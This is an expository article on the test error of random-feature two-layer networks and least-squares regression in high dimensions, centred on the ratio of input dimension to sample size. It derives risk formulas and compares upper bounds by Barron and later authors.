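# The test error of two-layer networks with random first-layer weights in high dimensions, and the ratio d/n

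## The network, its risk and the ratio of dimension to samples

A random-feature network is a two-layer neural network whose first layer keeps its random initial weights while training adjusts only the output weights. It is one of the simplest nonlinear models in machine learning, and its prediction error has an exact formula in the limit of high-dimensional inputs and many training examples. The error depends on the input dimension d (the number of coordinates in each input), the sample size n (the number of labelled training examples) and the width N (the number of hidden neurons). The theory mainly concerns how the error depends on the ratios between these numbers, above all d/n.

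### The model and how to fit it

The network takes an input vector x with d coordinates and returns

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x), with i running from 1 to N.

Hidden neuron i has a weight vector wᵢ with d entries. It computes the inner product wᵢ·x and applies a fixed activation function σ to it, commonly ReLU, σ(u) = max(u, 0). The output weights aᵢ combine the N results into one number. The network has N(d + 1) weights in total, or about ten million for d = 1,000 and N = 10,000.

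Ordinary training adjusts all the weights to reduce the squared error on the training examples. This problem is not convex. The error surface can have many separate valleys, so the solution may depend on where training starts. Simple gradient methods nevertheless tend to reach a training error near zero. The usual explanation is that networks with more weights than samples have a perfect fit close to almost any starting point, but Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) describe this explanation as essentially conjectural in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*.

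A random-feature network avoids the difficulty. Each wᵢ is drawn independently, either uniformly from the unit sphere or from a Gaussian with variance 1/d per coordinate, and then stays fixed. The two choices are nearly the same when d is large. Inputs usually have length √d, so wᵢ·x has a variance of about one whatever the value of d. The numbers σ(wᵢ·x) are then N fixed features of the input, and f is linear in the remaining unknowns a₁, …, a_N. In the example above, training fits 10,000 weights instead of ten million.

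Let φ(x) be the vector of the N features, each divided by √N, a rescaling that the output weights absorb. Given training inputs x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ, the fit minimizes

Σⱼ (yⱼ − φ(xⱼ)·a)² + λ‖a‖².

The second term is the ridge penalty. It discourages large output weights, and the number λ ≥ 0 sets its strength. This is ridge regression, a standard method of linear statistics, applied to N nonlinear features. If Φ denotes the n × N matrix whose rows are the φ(xⱼ), and y the vector of labels, the solution for λ > 0 is

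â = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀy = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + λI)⁻¹y.

The first form inverts an N × N matrix and the second an n × n matrix. "Ridgeless" regression is the limit λ → 0. When the network has enough neurons to fit all the labels exactly, the limit is the exact fit with the smallest ‖a‖. Gradient descent on the output weights converges to the same solution if it starts from a = 0.

Papers scale the penalty differently. Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, average the squared errors over n and multiply the penalty by N/d, so their λ corresponds to (n/d)·λ in the formula above. A numerical value of λ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the paper's convention.

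### Where the model comes from

Random features began partly as a way to speed up kernel methods. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and a kernel method predicts a new label from the similarities between the new input and the training inputs. *Kernels as Features* (Balcan, Blum and Vempala, 2006) draws random unlabelled examples, rather than random network weights, and uses the kernel values between an input and these examples as the input's features. If a linear rule separates two classes with margin γ under the kernel, then about 1/γ² such features, up to logarithmic factors, keep the classes approximately separable.

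*Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (Rahimi and Recht, 2007) avoids handling an n × n matrix of similarities by replacing the kernel with the inner product of random feature vectors and running ridge regression on those features. The features were sinusoids of random projections and indicators of randomly placed grid cells. On a census data set with 18,000 examples in 119 dimensions, the sinusoids gave a relative error of 5% in 36 seconds, compared with 9% in 13 minutes for an exact support vector machine. On a forest-cover classification task, however, the sinusoids misclassified 11.6% of test points, compared with 2.2% for the exact method. *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (Rahimi and Recht, 2008) allows arbitrary random nonlinearities, a class that includes the network defined above, and bounds the test error in terms of the sample size and the number of nonlinearities.

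The link to neural networks is older, and Mei and Montanari trace it to Radford Neal's 1996 work on Bayesian neural networks. Montanari's 2025 lecture *Overparametrized models* lists the work of Neal, of Balcan, Blum and Vempala, and of Rahimi and Recht as origins of the model.

Theorists now use random features mostly as a simplified model of a neural network. The fitting problem is convex and has an explicit solution, so the error on new data is a statistical question that doesn't depend on whether an optimizer found a good minimum. The model also arises from a full network when the weights barely move during training. Misiakiewicz and Montanari show that a first-order Taylor expansion around the random initial weights splits into two sums. In the first, changes in the output weights multiply the random features σ(wᵢ·x). In the second, changes in the first-layer weights multiply the neural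 tangent features. Keeping only the first sum gives the random-feature network.

This simplification prevents the features from adapting to the task. *A duality framework for analyzing random feature and two-layer neural networks* (2023) cites Andrew Barron's result that, for certain classes of functions, a two-layer network with trainable first-layer weights avoids the curse of dimensionality, while every linear method, including random features, suffers from it.

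### Risk, bias and variance

To speak of error one needs a model of the data. The standard one is yⱼ = f*(xⱼ) + εⱼ, where f* is the unknown true function and εⱼ is label noise with mean zero and variance τ². In the simplest theory the inputs are uniform on the sphere of radius √d. The risk of a fitted function f̂ is the mean squared distance to the truth on a fresh input x:

R = E[(f*(x) − f̂(x))²].

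This definition leaves out the noise in the fresh label. The error measured against noisy test labels is R + τ² on average, so a fit with risk 0.05 on data with τ² = 0.25 has an average measured error of 0.30. Misiakiewicz and Montanari call R the excess test error and R + τ² the test error, whereas Mei and Montanari use "test error" for R itself.

The closed form of the ridge solution makes the prediction at x a weighted sum of the training labels, f̂(x) = Σⱼ sⱼ(x) yⱼ. The weights sⱼ(x) depend on the training inputs, the random first layer and λ, but not on the labels. Substituting yⱼ = f*(xⱼ) + εⱼ and averaging over the noise splits the risk into two parts:

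- bias = E[(f*(x) − Σⱼ sⱼ(x) f*(xⱼ))²],
- variance = τ² · E[Σⱼ sⱼ(x)²].

The bias is the risk of a fit to noise-free labels. The variance is the extra error from fitting the noise. It is proportional to τ² and does not depend on the true function.

This split averages only over the label noise and keeps the training inputs and first-layer weights fixed, whereas the usual textbook split averages over whole training sets. Error from an unlucky draw of the inputs or weights therefore counts as bias. The bias also includes the error from having too few samples to determine f*. When the labels are exact (τ² = 0), the whole risk is bias.

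R is random because it depends on the particular inputs, weights and noise. Mei and Montanari prove that in high dimension it concentrates around its average, so a single formula can describe the error of a typical network.

### Infinite width and kernel ridge regression

The second form of the ridge solution contains the features only through inner products, which define a kernel:

K_N(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ σ(wᵢ·x) σ(wᵢ·x′).

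The prediction becomes f̂(x) = Σⱼ cⱼ K_N(x, xⱼ), with coefficients c = (K + λI)⁻¹y, where K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs. There are n coefficients at every width, so, as *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) points out, their number stays finite even with infinitely many neurons.

K_N is an average over N independent random weight vectors. By the law of large numbers it converges, as N grows, to its expected value

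K(x, x′) = E[σ(w·x) σ(w·x′)],

where the expectation runs over a single random w. Kernel ridge regression is the same prediction formula with this limiting kernel in place of K_N. It is what a ridge-penalized random-feature network becomes at infinite width. Equivalently, it selects the function f that minimizes Σⱼ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ))² + λ‖f‖², where the norm ‖f‖ measures how large the output weights must be to represent f. Since the distribution of w has no preferred direction, the limiting kernel depends, for inputs of length √d, only on the angle between x and x′.

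Convergence at each pair of points does not determine how many neurons are enough. The n × n matrix built from K_N has rank at most N, so a network with fewer neurons than samples cannot reproduce arbitrary labels, whereas kernel ridge regression typically can as λ → 0. Dimension also matters. Rahimi and Recht prove that approximating the kernel to accuracy ε everywhere on a bounded region takes on the order of (d/ε²)·log(1/ε) of their sinusoidal features.

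### Why d, n and N grow together

Classical asymptotic statistics holds the dimension d fixed and lets the number of samples n go to infinity, so any error term proportional to d/n vanishes. This loses little when d = 10 and n = 5,000, because d/n is 0.002. But with d = 1,000 and the same n, d/n is 0.2, and the limit would drop an error term of size τ²·d/n even though it is a fifth of the noise variance τ².

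The covariance matrix of the inputs shows the same effect. Suppose the coordinates are independent with variance one, so that every eigenvalue of the true covariance matrix equals 1. Fixed-d theory predicts that the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix will also be close to 1. But when d and n are both large, they spread over the interval from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))², by a classical theorem of Marchenko and Pastur. For d = 1,000 and n = 5,000, this interval is roughly 0.31 to 2.09, so even with five samples per dimension, the sample variance is about twice the true variance in some directions and less than a third of it in others.

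Results for fixed d can also mislead about the width. General approximation theorems guarantee that, for fixed d, enough neurons can represent any reasonable function. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, tested random features on a simple quadratic target, the sum of the squares of half the coordinates minus the sum of the squares of the other half. They used between 20 and 100 dimensions, a shifted ReLU activation, least squares for the output weights and 1,500 fresh test points. The networks did no better than a constant prediction. A number of neurons proportional to d could represent this target if the first-layer weights suited it, so the failure comes from the random weights. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that when the number of neurons N is well below d², a random-feature network cannot beat linear regression on the raw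 inputs, which on this target does no better than a constant.

High-dimensional theory therefore lets d, n and N go to infinity together, along one of two kinds of path.

In the proportional regime, the ratios N/d and n/d converge to fixed positive numbers. The risk then tends to a limit that depends on these ratios, so the effect of d/n does not vanish. Such limits can describe networks of practical size. Mei and Montanari simulated ReLU networks with three samples per dimension at several values of d, averaging over 20 runs each, and the simulated risks agreed closely with their limiting curve.

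In the polynomial regime, n and N grow as fixed powers of d, for instance n = d^1.5 and N = d^2.5. If the power for n exceeds 1, d/n tends to zero and no longer appears in the limiting risk. The remaining, coarser question is which degrees of polynomial the network can learn at all. This question matters once n is far larger than d, because when d = 1,000 a general quadratic form has 500,500 coefficients, too many to determine from any plausible multiple of d samples.

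A real data set has a single d and a single n, so it can be read as an instance of either regime. For example, d = 1,000 and n = 5,000 satisfy both n = 5d and n ≈ d^1.23, but the two scalings give different approximations for the same network. Under the proportional scaling, n = 5d, the error in learning a linear target depends on n/d = 5, whereas under the other scaling that error vanishes if the network is wide enough. The proportional scaling is more informative at these sizes because d/n = 0.2 is not close to zero.

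### Naming the ratios

The literature uses both d/n and its inverse. Mei and Montanari write γ = d/n when they review ordinary least squares and ψ₂ = n/d for their own model. More data makes d/n smaller and n/d larger, so a curve plotted against one is reversed when plotted against the other. The symbol for the width also varies. *Universality of empirical risk minimization* (2022) uses p, while *A duality framework for analyzing random feature and two-layer neural networks* uses m. Because p can also stand for the number of coefficients in a linear model, p/n equals N/n for random features but d/n for regression on the raw inputs.

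| Ratio | Meaning | Value for d = 1,000, n = 5,000, N = 10,000 | Other symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| d/n | dimension-to-sample ratio | 0.2 | γ, in least squares on raw inputs |
| n/d | samples per input dimension | 5 | ψ₂ |
| N/d | neurons per input dimension | 10 | ψ₁ |
| N/n | neurons per sample | 2 | ψ₁/ψ₂, or p/n |

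## Why fitting d linear coefficients costs d/n

The d/n term already appears in ordinary linear regression, with no hidden neurons at all. Suppose that the true function is linear, f*(x) = β·x, that the inputs have d independent Gaussian coordinates with variance one, and that the label noise has variance τ². Least squares without a ridge penalty estimates β by the vector β̂ that minimizes the squared error on the n training examples. When n is greater than d + 1, its risk, averaged over training sets, is exactly

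τ²d/(n − d − 1).

For d = 1,000 and n = 5,000, this is 0.25τ². Breiman and Freedman derived the formula in 1983, and Belkin, Hsu and Xu extended it to d > n in *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019).

### Where the formula comes from

The error is easiest to compute at the training inputs. The n labels form a vector in n dimensions, and the linear functions with d coefficients can produce only the vectors in a d-dimensional subspace. Least squares projects the labels onto that subspace. The noise vector has an average squared length of nτ², spread evenly over all directions, so the projection keeps a fraction d/n of it, which is dτ². Averaged over the n training inputs, the error is τ²d/n, or τ²/n for each coefficient.

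A fresh input costs more, because it can point in a direction that the training inputs happen to cover poorly. Let X be the n × d matrix whose rows are the training inputs, and ε the vector of label noise. Then

β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = β + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε.

The second term averages to zero over the noise, so the bias is zero. Its covariance matrix is τ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. Since the coordinates of a fresh input are independent with variance one, the mean squared prediction error equals ‖β̂ − β‖², and averaging over the noise gives

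R = τ² · tr[(XᵀX)⁻¹],

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries.

For Gaussian inputs, XᵀX is a Wishart matrix, and the mean of its inverse has a closed form. The j-th diagonal entry of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is one divided by the squared length of the part of X's j-th column that is perpendicular to the other d − 1 columns. Only this part helps to estimate coefficient j, because changing the other coefficients can reproduce the effect of the rest of the column. The column has n independent Gaussian entries, and removing d − 1 directions leaves n − d + 1 dimensions, so the squared length follows a chi-squared distribution with n − d + 1 degrees of freedom. The reciprocal of a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom has mean 1/(k − 2) when k > 2, so each diagonal entry averages 1/(n − d − 1). The d diagonal entries therefore sum to d/(n − d − 1) on average, which gives the formula.

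### How the cost grows with d/n

When d and n grow together with the ratio γ = d/n below 1, the risk tends to τ²γ/(1 − γ). The inputs need not be Gaussian. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) state the limit in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* for inputs built from independent coordinates with a finite fourth moment.

| Samples per dimension, n/d | d/n | Limiting risk, in units of τ² | Exact risk at d = 100, in units of τ² |
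|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.909 | 10 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |

When d/n is small, the risk is close to τ²d/n, because γ/(1 − γ) = γ + γ² + γ³ + … and the later terms are much smaller than the first. This approximation is about 10% too low with ten samples per dimension and about 1% too low with a hundred. In this range, doubling the data roughly halves the risk.

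The risk diverges as d/n approaches 1. This follows from the trace formula, in which each direction in input space contributes noise in inverse proportion to the variance of the training inputs along it. The true variance is 1 in every direction, but at n/d = 1.1 the smallest sample variance is near 0.002 by the Marchenko–Pastur law, so the fit amplifies noise in that direction by a factor of more than 400. At finite size, the expected risk is infinite when d is n − 1, n or n + 1. The risk for any single Gaussian data set is still finite, but very large values are common enough to make the average infinite.

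Well before that point, the fit does worse than predicting zero everywhere. The zero prediction has risk F1², the variance of the linear target, which here equals ‖β‖². The signal-to-noise ratio ρ is F1²/τ², since the target has no nonlinear part. As Hastie and colleagues point out, least squares beats the zero prediction only if d/n is below ρ/(ρ + 1). For ρ = 4, d/n must be below 0.8, so least squares needs more than 1.25 samples per dimension.

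Once d exceeds n, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the labels exactly, and ridgeless regression selects the one with the smallest length. Its limiting risk, for isotropic inputs (uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance) that are also independent, is

F1²(1 − 1/γ) + τ²/(γ − 1).

The first term is bias. The n training inputs span only n of the d dimensions, and the minimum-norm solution sets β̂ to zero in the others. A randomly oriented n-dimensional subspace contains on average a fraction n/d of ‖β‖², so the fit loses the remaining fraction 1 − n/d even when the labels have no noise. The second term is variance, which falls as d grows because the fit can match the same noisy labels with more but smaller coefficients. The variance at d = 2n is τ², the same as at d = n/2.

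As d/n increases beyond 1, one of these terms grows and the other shrinks. If ρ is at most 1, the minimum-norm fit never has lower risk than predicting zero in this range. If ρ = 4, it has lower risk once d/n exceeds 4/3, and its risk is lowest in this range at d = 2n, where it is 3τ², compared with 4τ² for predicting zero. As d/n grows further, the risk rises back towards F1², because n samples reveal a vanishing share of β.

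### Why no estimator does much better without prior knowledge

Mourtada (2019) proves in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* that least squares has the smallest worst-case risk of all estimators, linear or not, so the excess error is not a fault of least squares. An estimator's worst-case risk is its expected risk at the β that is worst for it. The result holds for n ≥ d and any input distribution that puts no probability on any hyperplane through the origin. Even an estimator that uses the input distribution or the noise level cannot achieve a smaller worst-case risk.

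In the proof, β is drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred at zero. Ridge regression then has the lowest average risk. As the Gaussian widens without bound, the ridge penalty shrinks to zero and this average risk rises to the risk of least squares. An estimator's worst-case risk is at least as large as its average risk, so no estimator can have a smaller worst-case risk than least squares, though another estimator can do better at a particular β.

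Mourtada also proves a lower bound on the minimax risk that holds for every input distribution:

τ²d/(n − d + 1).

The proof of the bound uses leverage, the amount by which an example's fitted value moves when its own label rises by one. The leverages of n + 1 examples add up to d, so their average is d/(n + 1). The minimax risk equals τ² times the expectation of ℓ/(1 − ℓ), where ℓ is the leverage of a fresh example added to the training set. Because this function is convex, the expectation is smallest when all leverages are equal, and substituting the average gives the lower bound τ²d/(n + 1 − d). For d = 1,000 and n = 5,000, the bound is 0.2499τ² and the exact risk for Gaussian inputs is 0.2501τ², so Gaussian inputs are close to the most favourable possible.

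When n is below d, the minimax risk is infinite because β can be arbitrarily large in directions orthogonal to all the inputs. The finite minimum-norm risk above assumes a β of fixed length.

Some knowledge of β can reduce the risk below that of least squares. Ayme and Loureiro (2025), in *Breaking the curse of dimensionality for linear rules*, study rules whose predictions are weighted sums of the training labels, and average the risk over a distribution of possible β. If all directions of β are equally likely and its length is known, the best such rule is ridge regression with penalty λ = dτ²/F1². For ρ = 4, the asymptotic ridge formula in Bach (2023), *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections*, gives a risk of 1.42τ² at n/d = 1.1, compared with 10τ² for least squares. The ridge and least-squares risks are 0.70τ² and τ² at n/d = 2, and 0.108τ²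 and 0.111τ² at n/d = 10. Knowing the length of β therefore removes most of the least-squares risk near d = n, but only about 3% of it with ten samples per dimension, where the d/n error is nearly unavoidable.

### A linear network with a random first layer

A random-feature network with the activation σ(u) = u connects least squares to the two-layer model, because it computes a linear function of the input. Its coefficient vector is β̂ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ, a combination of the N random weight vectors. *Generalization of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2020) derives the network's limiting risk for Gaussian inputs, a linear target, a Gaussian first layer and no ridge penalty.

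Suppose first that N and n both exceed d. The random vectors then span the whole input space, so the network can represent every linear function. The training error depends only on which function the network computes, and with n > d a single linear function minimizes it. Training the output weights must therefore arrive at the least-squares solution on the raw inputs, and the limiting risk is again

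τ²γ/(1 − γ), with γ = d/n.

The risk does not depend on the width N. For d = 1,000 and n = 5,000, it is 0.25τ² whether the network has 1,000 neurons or a million. Even a network with N > n cannot fit all the labels, because its features are linear combinations of only d inputs, so the risk has no peak at N = n.

With fewer neurons than input dimensions, β̂ can reach only an N-dimensional subspace, and the risk becomes

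F1² · (1 − N/d)/(1 − N/n) + τ² · N/(n − N).

The network now fits N coefficients instead of d, so N replaces d in the variance, but it misses a fraction 1 − N/d of the signal. The missed part acts like extra label noise when the N coefficients are estimated, which produces the factor 1/(1 − N/n) in the bias. With d = 1,000, n = 5,000 and ρ = 4, a network of 500 neurons has a variance of 0.11τ² and a bias of 2.22τ². At 900 neurons the total is 0.71τ², still almost three times the risk at N = d.

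As N rises from 0 to d, the predicted risk changes monotonically from F1² to τ²γ/(1 − γ), so adding neurons lowers the risk whenever least squares beats the zero prediction. Bach finds the same variance, τ²N/(n − N), for correlated inputs, but the missed signal then depends on how β aligns with the correlations.

If d and N both exceed n, the width N affects the test error again. Many linear functions fit the labels, and the random first layer influences which one has the smallest output weights. The bias is N/(N − n) times that of minimum-norm regression on the raw inputs, and the variance is τ²n/(d − n) + τ²n/(N − n). Both diverge as N falls to n. At d = N = 2n, the bias and variance are twice their raw-input values, and the excess disappears only as N/n tends to infinity.

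### What the law assumes

The formula τ²γ/(1 − γ) needs a linear target, or at least one whose nonlinear part is negligible. Belkin and colleagues show the effect of a violation in a Gaussian model where the target also depends on inputs that the regression leaves out. If these inputs contribute variance M, the risk is

M + (M + τ²) · d/(n − d − 1).

The part of the target function that the linear fit omits adds to the test error in two ways. The fit can't represent it, and it acts as noise in estimating the coefficients. A d/n term would therefore remain even if the labels had no noise.

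When n > d, the inputs don't need to be isotropic, although analyses usually assume they are. An invertible linear change of the inputs leaves the set of linear functions unchanged, so the least-squares prediction stays the same and Mourtada's minimax risk doesn't depend on the covariance matrix. Correlations do matter when d > n, because the minimum-norm solution depends on the choice of coordinates.

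When n > d, the risk depends on how evenly leverage is spread across the examples. In high dimension, inputs with independent coordinates nearly all have the same length after rescaling to unit covariance, and nearly the same leverage. If some inputs are much longer than others, leverage concentrates on a few examples and the risk is higher, so γ/(1 − γ) becomes a lower bound. When inputs are discrete, for example when every coordinate is +1 or −1, there is a tiny probability that two coordinates agree in all n examples, and the data then cannot separate their coefficients. This makes the minimax expected risk infinite, although the risk of a typical large data set still approaches the usual limit.

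The noise must be independent of the inputs and have a finite variance. It matters less whether the noise is independent from one example to another. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Prediction Risk and Estimation Risk of the Ridgeless Least Squares Estimator*, allow errors that are clustered or correlated over time, and find that the variance depends on these errors only through the trace of their covariance matrix. For Gaussian inputs, the average noise variance replaces τ².

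When the noise has infinite variance, the risk can fall more slowly than d/n. *Optimal Linear Regression Without a Variance* (2026) considers noise with a finite moment only of some order α below 2, and constructs a case in which the prediction error before squaring cannot shrink faster than (d/n)^((α−1)/α). For α = 1.5, squaring this gives a risk of order (d/n)^(2/3), so halving the risk takes almost three times as much data instead of twice as much.

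## Upper bounds that contain d/n and what they assume

The least-squares formula applies only to linear targets. For nonlinear targets, older results give upper bounds on the risk, several of which contain d/n. These bounds hold for every target function in a large class and for almost any input distribution, but the actual risk may be far below them.

### Barron's bound for sigmoidal networks

Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, studied two-layer networks with a sigmoidal activation, meaning a bounded function that levels off at one constant on the far left and at another on the far right. Least squares fits all the weights, including those in the first layer. For inputs in the cube [−1, 1]^d and labels in a known bounded interval, the risk is at most a constant times

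C²/N + (Nd/n) log n.

(Barron's paper writes n for the number of neurons and N for the sample size, so the formula looks reversed there.)

The number C measures how strongly the target oscillates. Suppose f* is a superposition of waves, f*(x) = ∫ e^{iω·x} f̃(ω) dω, where ω is a vector of d frequencies and f̃(ω) is the amplitude of the wave. Then

C = ∫ ‖ω‖₁ |f̃(ω)| dω,

where ‖ω‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of ω. Fast waves with large amplitudes make C large. On the cube, f* never differs from its value at the origin by more than C.

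The term C²/N bounds the approximation error, which remains even with unlimited data. A function with finite C is an average of step functions of w·x over some probability distribution of the weights. The average of N neurons drawn from this distribution has a mean squared error of order C²/N, so at least one network with N neurons is that accurate. The right distribution depends on f*, so training has to fit the first layer.

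The term (Nd/n) log n bounds the estimation error. The network has N(d + 2) + 1 weights, counting the constant offsets. Barron rounds each weight to a grid, so that only finitely many networks remain, and the logarithm of their number is of order Nd log n. Choosing among M candidates by least squares adds an error of about (log M)/n. Each weight therefore adds about (log n)/n to the error, much as each coefficient adds τ²/n in linear regression. The network has about Nd weights, however, while linear regression has d coefficients.

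More neurons lower the approximation error and raise the estimation error. The two terms are equal at N = C√(n/(d log n)), and each is then

C√((d/n) log n).

The bound now depends on the square root of d/n, which makes it much larger. For d = 100, n = 10,000 and C = 1, d/n is 0.01 but C√((d/n) log n) is 0.30. The best width is about three neurons, and at N = 3 the two terms add up to 0.61. These figures leave out the constants in Barron's theorem, which include an overall factor of 2.5 in one version. Predicting the value f*(0) everywhere has a risk of at most C² = 1, so the theorem guarantees very little at this sample size. A hundred times more data would lower 0.30 to 0.037, a factor of eight.

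C can also depend on d. *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Barron, 1993) lists many functions for which C grows only like √d or d. For the function that compares two d-bit integers, C is at most 2πd(d + 1). But C grows exponentially with d for many functions that depend only on the length of x, and for many products of one-dimensional functions.

### Frozen features and the exponent 2/d

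The approximation rate C²/N needs a first layer that adapts to the target. Barron's 1993 paper also considers N features that are fixed in advance, so that only the output weights can adapt. Whatever the features are, some function with constant at most C has a squared approximation error of at least

(κC/d)² · N^(−2/d)

for inputs uniform on the unit cube, where κ is a universal constant no smaller than about 0.005.

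The proof uses cosine waves with whole-number frequencies, which are orthogonal to each other. Combinations of N features cannot approximate all of 2N orthogonal waves well, because even the best combinations miss, on average, at least half of a wave's squared size. In high dimensions, so many waves have low frequencies that 2N of them have frequencies of at most about d·N^(1/d). A low-frequency wave can have a large amplitude without exceeding the limit on C, so the features approximate at least one of these waves with a large error.

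At d = 100 the exponent 2/d is 0.02, so halving N^(−2/d) takes 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as many features. But the factor in front is only about 2 × 10⁻⁹ when C = 1, so the theorem rules out a fast rate without showing that the error is large at any practical width. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that random features with far fewer than d² neurons cannot beat linear regression, which is more informative at practical widths.

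Rahimi and Recht nevertheless prove a bound for frozen random features in which N^(−2/d) does not appear. They consider classification with labels ±1 and a loss whose slope is at most L, such as the hinge loss of support vector machines. Their algorithm draws the first-layer weights from a density p and then fits the output weights, none of which may exceed B/N in absolute value. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, its expected loss exceeds the best loss in a reference class by at most a constant times

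LB(1/√n + 1/√N)√(log(1/δ)).

The reference class contains the functions f(x) = ∫ α(w) φ(x; w) dw with |α(w)| ≤ B·p(w), where φ(x; w) is the feature with weights w and p(w) is the density from which the algorithm samples w. The largest coefficient the target can have on a feature is therefore proportional to that feature's sampling density.

Rahimi and Recht's theorem does not conflict with Barron's lower bound because its condition |α(w)| ≤ B·p(w) excludes the waves that random features miss, unless B is large. Barron's proof shows that any N features miss at least half of the 2N waves on average, so there must be a fixed wave that random features miss by half on average. Rahimi and Recht instead argue that their theorem concerns one fixed target and holds with high probability over the features, whereas the target in the lower bound is chosen after the features. This does not fully explain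 the lack of conflict, because the wave that random features miss is also fixed in advance. Dimension enters the bound through B. If f* depends on one direction in a high-dimensional space, a uniform p rarely samples weights near that direction, and B can be huge or infinite.

Rudi and Rosasco show in *Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features* (2017) that ridge regression achieves the rate 1/√n with only about √n log n random features. This is fewer than balancing 1/√n against 1/√N suggests, which is as many neurons as samples.

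### Replacing d by its logarithm

Barron's factor d comes from counting first-layer weight vectors. A grid that has a point within ε of every vector with ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 needs about (1/ε)^d points, so the logarithm of the count is about d log(1/ε). Klusowski and Barron (2016), in *Risk Bounds for High-dimensional Ridge Function Combinations Including Neural Networks*, count the functions w·x instead. A vector with ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 is a weighted average of signed coordinate directions, so an average of about 1/ε² randomly chosen signed coordinates of x approximates w·x with an error of about ε. The logarithm of the number of such averages is of order (1/ε²) log d, which depends only weakly on d but grows much faster than d log(1/ε) as ε shrinks. As a result, the bound decreases more slowly as n grows.

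For a bounded activation with a bounded and Lipschitz derivative (one that changes at a limited rate), the resulting bound is of order

(v⁴ (log d)/n)^(1/3),

up to logarithmic factors in n that depend on the noise. Here v is the smallest total absolute output weight with which neurons from a given family can represent f*. The estimator minimizes the squared error plus a penalty that grows with this total. If the activation itself is Lipschitz but its derivative is not, the exponent of (log d)/n falls to 1/4.

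With v = 1, d = 100 and n = 10,000, the cube-root bound is 0.08 and Barron's is 0.30. At d = 100,000, with ten input dimensions per sample, the cube-root bound rises only to 0.10, while Barron's is too large to be useful. Klusowski and Barron find that the cube-root rate is better than their refinement of the d/n rate once d exceeds roughly n^(1/3), and that the fourth-root rate is better than that refinement once d exceeds roughly √n.

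E, Ma and Wu (2018), in *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Two-layer Neural Networks*, obtain a square root. Their bound is of order

γ²/N + γ√((log d)/n),

again up to logarithmic factors in n. The norm γ comes from representations of the target as f*(x) = ∫ a(w) σ(w·x) dπ(w), where π is a probability distribution over weight vectors with ‖w‖₁ = 1. It is the smallest possible root mean square of a(w). A sufficient condition for a finite γ is that ∫ ‖ω‖₁² |f̃(ω)| dω is finite, which restricts fast waves more than Barron's C does. The training penalty is proportional to the path norm, Σᵢ |aᵢ|·‖wᵢ‖₁. Since the estimation error does not depend on N, the bound also covers networks with far more neurons than samples.

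A target that is a single neuron, f*(x) = σ(w*·x), has γ = 1, but no square-integrable weighting of uniformly drawn neurons can represent it, so its norm for the corresponding kernel is infinite. E and colleagues measured how the error falls with n for this target and fitted a power law n^(−β). For the trained network, β was 1.18, 1.23 and 1.02 at d = 10, 100 and 1,000. For kernel ridge regression, which is the infinitely wide random-feature network, β was 0.50, 0.35 and 0.14. At β = 0.14, halving the error takes about 140 times as much data.

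### Conditions on the activation

| Bound | Order, up to factors of log n | First layer | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barron | C²/N + Nd/n | fitted | bounded, sigmoidal and Lipschitz |
| Klusowski and Barron | (v⁴ (log d)/n)^(1/3) | fitted | bounded and Lipschitz, with a Lipschitz derivative |
| E and colleagues | γ²/N + γ√((log d)/n) | fitted | positively homogeneous and Lipschitz |
| Rahimi and Recht | B(1/√n + 1/√N), for a Lipschitz loss | random and frozen | bounded |

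Barron's approximation theorem holds for every bounded sigmoid, even a discontinuous one. Multiplying the first-layer weights by a large number turns any sigmoid into nearly a step function, and the proof builds f* from steps. Because the sigmoid is bounded, each neuron's contribution is limited, so the variance of the average of N random neurons falls as 1/N. ReLU is not bounded, but the difference of two shifted ReLUs is a bounded ramp, so a ReLU network with 2N neurons can replace a sigmoidal network with N.

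The bound on the estimation error also requires the Lipschitz condition. Under this condition, rounding a first-layer weight by a small amount changes the neuron's output only slightly, so the proof can replace the continuum of networks with a finite grid. Barron also assumes that the sigmoid approaches its limits at least polynomially fast, so the first-layer weights need to grow only polynomially with N. This limits the logarithm of the number of grid points.

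Klusowski and Barron use the Lipschitz derivative to make the rounding step more accurate. The change in a neuron's output is then linear in the rounding error, plus a second-order remainder, and the linear part averages out because the rounding is random. ReLU is Lipschitz but its derivative is not, so it gets the exponent 1/4. On a bounded domain, the square of ReLU and its derivative are both Lipschitz.

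Positive homogeneity means that σ(cu) = cσ(u) for every c ≥ 0, which holds for ReLU and leaky ReLU. Doubling wᵢ and halving aᵢ then leaves the network unchanged, so only the product |aᵢ|·‖wᵢ‖₁ matters, and the path norm is the sum of these products. E and colleagues measure the richness of a class by its Rademacher complexity, which is how well its members can match n random signs. They use the Lipschitz condition to show that, up to a constant, neurons match random signs no better than the linear functions w·x with ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1. The best match among these linear functions uses a single coordinate, so the log d in the bound comes from taking the largest of 2d random averages, which is about √(2 log(2d)/n).

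Rahimi and Recht's proof does not require a continuous activation, because the first-layer weights stay fixed and so do not need to be rounded. Their experiments used step functions of single coordinates, which are discontinuous.

### How loose the bounds are

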